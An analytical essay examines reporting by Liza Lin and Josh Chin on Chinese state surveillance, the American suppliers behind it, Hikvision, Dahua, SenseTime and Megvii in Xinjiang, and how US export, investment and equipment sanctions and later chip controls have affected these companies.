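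Lin's and Kang's accounts of the early years are closer than their headlines suggest. Lin told The China Project that Western companies were selling whole systems to Chinese police around 2000 and only later switched to components. She said Sun Microsystems helped build the first national fingerprint database. Kang links IBM and Huadi to a national fingerprint database, so the companies may have worked on different parts or versions of it. IBM says it never sold China a fingerprinting product in violation of US law.

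The case that American companies designed the technology is weaker for the late 2010s. SenseTime and Megvii wrote their own recognition software, and Hikvision built its own cameras, though all three needed American chips or drives. Kang reports that Nvidia and Intel helped the three largest Chinese surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until sanctions stopped them, but also that Chinese companies have since built on the American foundation and replaced some of it. Bernot (2022), in *Transnational State-Corporate Symbiosis of Public Security*, describes the same shift over a longer period. Western exports of surveillance technology to China began in the late 1970s, and Chinese companies are now competing with their former suppliers and replacing them.

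The phrase "designed and built" fairly describes much of the early police data system, but it is an exaggeration for the camera networks that Lin mostly wrote about. Whether the sales broke American law is even less clear. Four lawyers told the AP that the sales could have violated the spirit of the export rules, if not the letter, which the companies denied.

### Hikvision and Dahua in Xinjiang

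In Lin and Chin's 2019 article, a Hikvision spokesperson acknowledged that the company had worked in Xinjiang and that one of its projects was at an "education and training center", as The Hill reports. This was the government's name for the internment camps. Most of the detailed evidence on Hikvision and Dahua in Xinjiang comes from other people.

Much of it comes from IPVM, an American publication about the security camera industry. In 2018 its reporter Charles Rollet found that the two companies had won government-backed projects in Xinjiang worth more than $1 billion in total. One of Hikvision's contracts was for facial recognition cameras at 967 mosques in a single county. The $1 billion total can include construction and years of maintenance, so it overstates what the companies earned from cameras.

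IPVM found evidence that Hikvision and Dahua had developed software to pick out Uyghurs. In 2019 Hikvision was advertising a camera in China that it said could distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese, and it removed the page after IPVM asked about it. In 2021 IPVM and the Los Angeles Times reported on Dahua documents that described "real-time Uighur warnings" for police. Dahua has denied developing products that target any ethnic group, which is hard to reconcile with the documents. The documents show that Dahua described such a feature, but they don't show that it worked or that a police force used it.

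Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its five police projects in Xinjiang. Hikvision later published his conclusion that it had not entered the projects intending to take part in human rights abuses. In 2023 IPVM reported on a recording in which Prosper said the wording of some contracts was troubling because it concerned Uyghurs as a group rather than criminal suspects.

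Both statements can be true, since a company can sign a contract aimed at an ethnic group purely to make money. Hikvision hasn't published the full review, so outsiders can't check how Prosper judged the company's intentions. Hikvision has a lot to lose abroad, where Setiwaldi says it sells to 155 countries.

### Whether blaming American suppliers excuses Beijing

Kuo asked Chin on the Sinica podcast whether the book's attention to Silicon Valley might come across as a sophisticated form of "whataboutism", answering criticism of the Chinese government by pointing to someone else's faults. Chin replied that he and Lin had wanted to give the most comprehensive picture they could. He told The China Project that the Chinese state uses surveillance to threaten people and also to make their lives easier, and that it relies on a lot of American technology for both.

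This explains why the suppliers belong in the book, but the worry has some basis. When the AP asked the Xinjiang government about its surveillance, Kang reports, it replied that Western countries used the same technology and called the United States "a true surveillance state". The contracts provide a better answer to the charge. The order that names a Seagate drive also names the police bureau that wanted it, so it is evidence against both the supplier and the buyer. Chin made a related point to Barboza, saying that American companies invented many of the most sophisticated techniques but no other state had combined them with its own power so comprehensively.

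### Contracts disappear from public view

Lin's method has become harder to repeat. In an interview Beketova published in February 2026, Lin said that government contracts had been freely available in China about a decade earlier, but that the authorities had since pulled them. She thought they did not want outsiders to know what software or how many cameras they were buying.

They haven't removed every record. Kondi could still use Xinjiang project records from 2024 and 2025, including the Yanqi school's parts list. But a researcher who finds fewer police orders for American chips today can't tell whether the police are buying fewer chips or publishing fewer orders.

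## US blacklists and chip controls, and how the companies fared

The United States had been restricting exports to police in Xinjiang for more than two years when they bought Seagate and Western Digital hard drives in 2022. It had also barred Americans from buying shares in several surveillance companies, and late in 2022 it stopped approving most new cameras from Hikvision and Dahua. Three agencies run these measures, and each restricts something different.

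| Measure | What it restricts | Which of the four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Exports of American goods and technology to the firm | All four, since October 2019 |
| Investment blacklist (Treasury Department) | Americans' trading in the firm's shares | Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, since 2021 |
| Equipment rules (Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator) | Import and sale of the firm's new equipment in the United States | Hikvision and Dahua, since November 2022 |

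The Entity List restricts what suppliers may sell to a listed company. Lau (2021), in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*, mistakenly called it an import ban, but an American shop could go on selling Hikvision cameras after 2019.

### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave the official reasons for the first listings in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The rule took effect on 9 October 2019 and named 28 organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus under it and the police college. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. The rule linked all 28 to "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities,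 and said the companies were enabling it. It didn't cite a contract or product for any of them.

A supplier needs a licence for anything covered by American export rules if a listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. Officials presume they will refuse the licence, except for a few kinds of goods that they judge case by case, such as equipment that protects people from chemical or biological agents. A committee drawn from several departments can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

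The rules usually cover goods made abroad, even those sold under American brands, only if American parts or technology account for more than a quarter of their value. Seagate and Western Digital do much of their manufacturing in Asia, which may explain how some of their drives could still legally reach the Xinjiang police.

Lin told Barboza that the United States had not used the list for human rights purposes before the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department formally confirmed in March 2023 that protecting human rights worldwide was a ground for listing, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. On the same day, the department added five Xinjiang subsidiaries of Hikvision. The Federal Register (2023) gives almost the same reasons for them as for the 2019 group. Three of the five have the names of counties where Hikvision had contracts to build and run police surveillance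 systems.

Hikvision itself had been on the list since 2019, but its subsidiaries needed their own listings because a listing doesn't automatically cover separate companies that the listed firm owns.

### One SenseTime on the list

Lin used SenseTime to explain this gap. She told Barboza that when the company went public, it said that the Entity List named only one of its companies, in Beijing, and that American suppliers could still sell to the others.

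The 2019 rule partly supports SenseTime's reading. The entry is for "Sense Time" and gives a single address in a Beijing science park, whereas Hikvision's entry lists addresses in Hangzhou and Urumqi. But "Sense Time" is a brand, not a full company name, so a cautious supplier might refuse to deal with any part of the group. A sister company also could not legally buy chips and pass them to the Beijing unit, because the Beijing unit would then be the end user. But it could buy chips for its own use, and in a group that shares research and software, the Beijing unit might still benefit.

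In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close gaps of this kind with its affiliates rule. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), a law firm's summary, the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by blacklisted organisations. Even while the rule was in force, a temporary licence allowed some deals it would otherwise have restricted. The government suspended it after six weeks, from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China.

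The rule is currently suspended. Under the first suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), it would have come back into force on 10 November 2026. Just before that date, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return then unless the Bureau extends the suspension again or changes it.

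Even if the rule were in force, it would restrict Hikvision more than SenseTime, because restrictions pass down from an owner to its subsidiaries. Hikvision's main company is on the list, so the rule would have covered its five Xinjiang subsidiaries without a separate listing. If the Beijing unit is the only listed SenseTime company, the rule would cover the companies that unit owns but not its parent or sister companies. To close the gap Lin described, the Commerce Department would have to list the parent.

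### SenseTime's share sale

In December 2021, SenseTime planned to raise up to $767 million in Hong Kong by selling 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each. On 10 December, the day it was due to set the price, the Treasury put the company on the investment blacklist.

The official reasons were more specific than those for the Entity List. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen had developed facial recognition programs that could determine ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. In patent applications, the subsidiary had highlighted the ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded.

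The blacklist bars Americans from buying or selling the named company's publicly traded securities, or funds designed to track them. It doesn't freeze the company's assets or stop it from selling its products. Three days later SenseTime postponed the share sale and promised to refund investors.

SenseTime reopened the sale on 20 December with the same number of shares and price range, but without American investors. Cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy a fixed amount, raised their commitment from $450 million to $511 million, or from 58 to 67 percent of the planned total, according to Biometric Update's *SenseTime relies on investor rebalance for $767M Hong Kong IPO relaunch*. They included the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund and Shanghai Xuhui Capital, both backed by the Chinese state. Trading began on 30 December, 13 days later than planned.

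The measure delayed SenseTime's listing by about two weeks and lost it some American buyers, but the listing still went ahead. It also came too late to keep out early American backers such as Silver Lake, which Lau reported already held 3 percent of the company. The measure was meant to punish SenseTime for helping the state, but the relaunched sale left the company more reliant on state investors.

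As with the Entity List, the exact company name mattered. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, but the company selling the shares was SenseTime Group Inc. It told investors that the sanctions didn't prevent Americans from buying or trading its class B shares, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. It still excluded Americans from the sale because of the "dynamic and evolving nature" of American rules.

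By the company's own reading of the law, investors who could legally have bought in stayed out from caution. Suppliers may be just as cautious about SenseTime companies that aren't on the Entity List. Lin is right that the wording of the listing allows workarounds, but she probably understates how much companies avoid anything connected with a listed name.

The U.S. Treasury Department added eight Chinese technology firms to the investment blacklist on 16 December 2021 (*Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*). Megvii, one of the eight, said its daily operations would not suffer. It had already given up on listing in Hong Kong and had applied in March 2021 to list in Shanghai, where it needed American investors less. It withdrew the Shanghai application in November 2024.

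### The equipment ban

The November 2022 measure affected American customers more directly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans the Import and Sale of Chinese Equipment* (2022) explains that companies can't import, advertise or sell telecommunications equipment in the United States without the FCC's authorisation. The commission keeps new products off the market by refusing to authorise them.

The Associated Press (2022) reported that Hikvision and Dahua could still get approval if they assured the commission that nobody would use the equipment for public safety, the security of government buildings or other national security purposes. The order applied only to future approvals, so shops could keep selling older models. In October 2025 the commission voted to let itself, in some cases, bar equipment it had already approved.

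The order covered the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates from the start, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Bans Equipment Authorizations For Chinese Telecommunications And Video Surveillance Equipment*. It is also easier to enforce than an export control, because a camera has a model number and needs approval before it goes on sale in the United States, while a chip can be resold several times abroad.

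### Lin's view of the sanctions

When Barboza asked whether the Entity List had been effective, Lin said it was "hard to tell" because the supply chain was so murky. She thought the list was much clearer as a political message from the United States that what was happening in Xinjiang was wrong.

Lin told The China Project in September 2022 that graphics chips were difficult to restrict because they run video games and much else besides facial recognition. Earlier trade blacklists dealt mainly with military equipment or supercomputers, which had few uses and few buyers. While writing about new restrictions on an Nvidia chip, she searched for it on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and found several sellers offering versions of it.

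The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* describes a contract that IPVM found in 2023. Chengmai, a county on the southern island of Hainan, awarded the 85-page, $6 million contract in December 2022. It specified a Hikvision product with Nvidia hardware, and its "standard configuration" included software for detecting Uyghurs. Hikvision had said five months earlier that it no longer supplied such software.

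The contract specified Hikvision products but went to another company, according to a correction to the article. It doesn't prove that Nvidia broke the rules, because Hikvision could have bought the chips before October 2019 or from a distributor afterwards. It does show that Hikvision could still offer a product with American chips three years after it was blacklisted. If the specification was accurate, the political message had changed Hikvision's public statements more than its products.

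Washington's message has also become less clear since Lin described it. The US suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade deal, which suggested that at least some of its controls were negotiable, though the suspension didn't take any company off the Entity List.

### Her proposals

Lin wanted the American government to put more resources into enforcement, and suppliers to find out who their final customers were. Nvidia told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". A check on Nvidia's direct customers might have found only a distributor. Finding Hikvision would have required the distributor to check its own customers too, and so on down the chain.

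A camera maker needs a steady supply of thousands of matching chips, and a distributor selling that many should be able to find out where they are going. Better checks could therefore make it harder for Hikvision to manufacture products with American chips. They would do little about someone buying a single graphics card on Taobao, so they probably wouldn't stop a police bureau from equipping one room.

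She also wanted the United States to act with its allies, since Chinese companies could otherwise buy the same chips through a European country or another middleman. Britain and Canada joined the sanctions on Burma's military leaders that the Treasury announced in December 2021, but the United States acted alone against SenseTime in the same announcement. Cooperation from allies would not have been enough, because chips can also pass through countries that have no such agreement with Washington.

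Her most ambitious idea was a global standard for technologies such as AI-enabled cameras, which China would help write. She believes China wants to be a responsible global player and that the lack of accepted rules left it free to experiment. Kuo, the podcast's host, was pessimistic because China and the United States led the world in these technologies but were barely talking to each other.

A bigger problem with a standard is that a lack of rules doesn't explain Xinjiang, where the authorities used cameras in a deliberate campaign of detention, though it might explain why Chinese estate agents began scanning visitors' faces. Beijing would probably insist on exempting its security agencies, as China's privacy law already does. The European Union's AI Act, which restricts live facial recognition by police, also exempts national security. A standard might do more good in the countries that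 buy Chinese Safe City systems, whose governments could make it a condition of purchase.

### What the companies' results show

The sanctions coincided with a slump in Chinese local government finances and, from 2023, a rush into generative AI. The companies' total revenues don't show how much each of these mattered, but sales by type of customer give some indication.

Hikvision's revenue grew by 28 percent in 2021, two years after the United States put it on the Entity List, and by only about 2 percent in 2022. In 2024, according to its annual report, its sales to public-sector customers in China fell by about 12 percent while its overseas sales rose by about 8 percent. The fall in China more likely came from the property slump, which had cost local governments much of their income from land sales, than from American sanctions. Sanctions should hurt sales abroad or the supply of parts, but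 they give a Chinese city no reason to buy fewer cameras. Growth in other overseas markets may still hide losses in the United States. In the first half of 2025, Hikvision's revenue rose by 1.5 percent and its profit by about 12 percent.

The damage from sanctions is clearer at Dahua, which sold its American subsidiary in early 2024. Its total revenue that year was still almost unchanged, at about 32 billion yuan. In the first half of 2025 its revenue rose by 2 percent and its profit by 37 percent, which suggests that sanctions were not crippling it.

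SenseTime changed much more. Its revenue grew by over a third in 2021, when it was already on the Entity List. In 2022 its income from city customers fell from 2.1 billion to 1.1 billion yuan. That was the year of the big lockdowns as well as SenseTime's first full year on the investment blacklist, which bans Americans from trading its shares but gives Chinese cities little reason to cancel orders. The weakness predated that blacklist. In August 2021, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Fortune that the company still had to find profitable growth "beyond government and security-related applications".

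Generative AI brought in 64 percent of SenseTime's revenue in 2024 and 77 percent in the first half of 2025. Total revenue rose 36 percent to 2.4 billion yuan in that half, but the company still lost about 1.5 billion yuan. Selling facial recognition to the police, the business Lin first noticed in 2017, is now a small part of the company. Large AI models need far more computing power than face-matching systems, so American chip controls may now matter more to SenseTime than either blacklist did.

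Megvii is still unlisted and, unlike the other three, doesn't publish regular results. Its co-founder Yin Qi became chairman in 2024 of the carmaker now called Qianli Technology. Both blacklists probably made it harder for Megvii to raise money, but heavy losses and tighter Chinese rules on new listings were obstacles too.

### From surveillance to chips and AI models

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. It also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips there. Days later, Lin and her colleague Karen Hao reported in the Journal that at least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies were American citizens.

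They found the 43 in company filings and on official websites, so the count is well documented. It shows how many people might have to choose between their job and their US citizenship, but not how many would leave. China kept the expertise of at least one of them, Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC. He stayed in his job and, whatever his reasons, was a Chinese citizen again by the time the company published its 2024 annual report.

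In July 2024 Lin reported in the Journal that the Chinese state was both helping and hindering the country's AI companies. It supported them with computing power and data, but it also tested their models' political answers before the models could be released to the public. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model should refuse to answer. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

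The article's headline warned that Beijing risked strangling the industry. That has not happened so far. Six months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at mathematics and programming. Political tests add cost and delay and restrict what people can learn from a model, but they don't seem to have made Chinese models much worse at technical work.

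A shortage of advanced chips has been a more serious obstacle, and Chinese companies have tried to get round it by renting chips abroad. In June 2025 Lin and Raffaele Huang described engineers carrying training data to rented servers in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to send such chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the final customer is headquartered in the United States.

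Whether the rule would have stopped the engineers in Malaysia depends partly on whether their 300 or so rented servers would count as "significant". But the rule avoids the problem that Lin found with SenseTime in 2022. It applies to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, so SenseTime could not get round it by renting the chips through a company that isn't on the Entity List.
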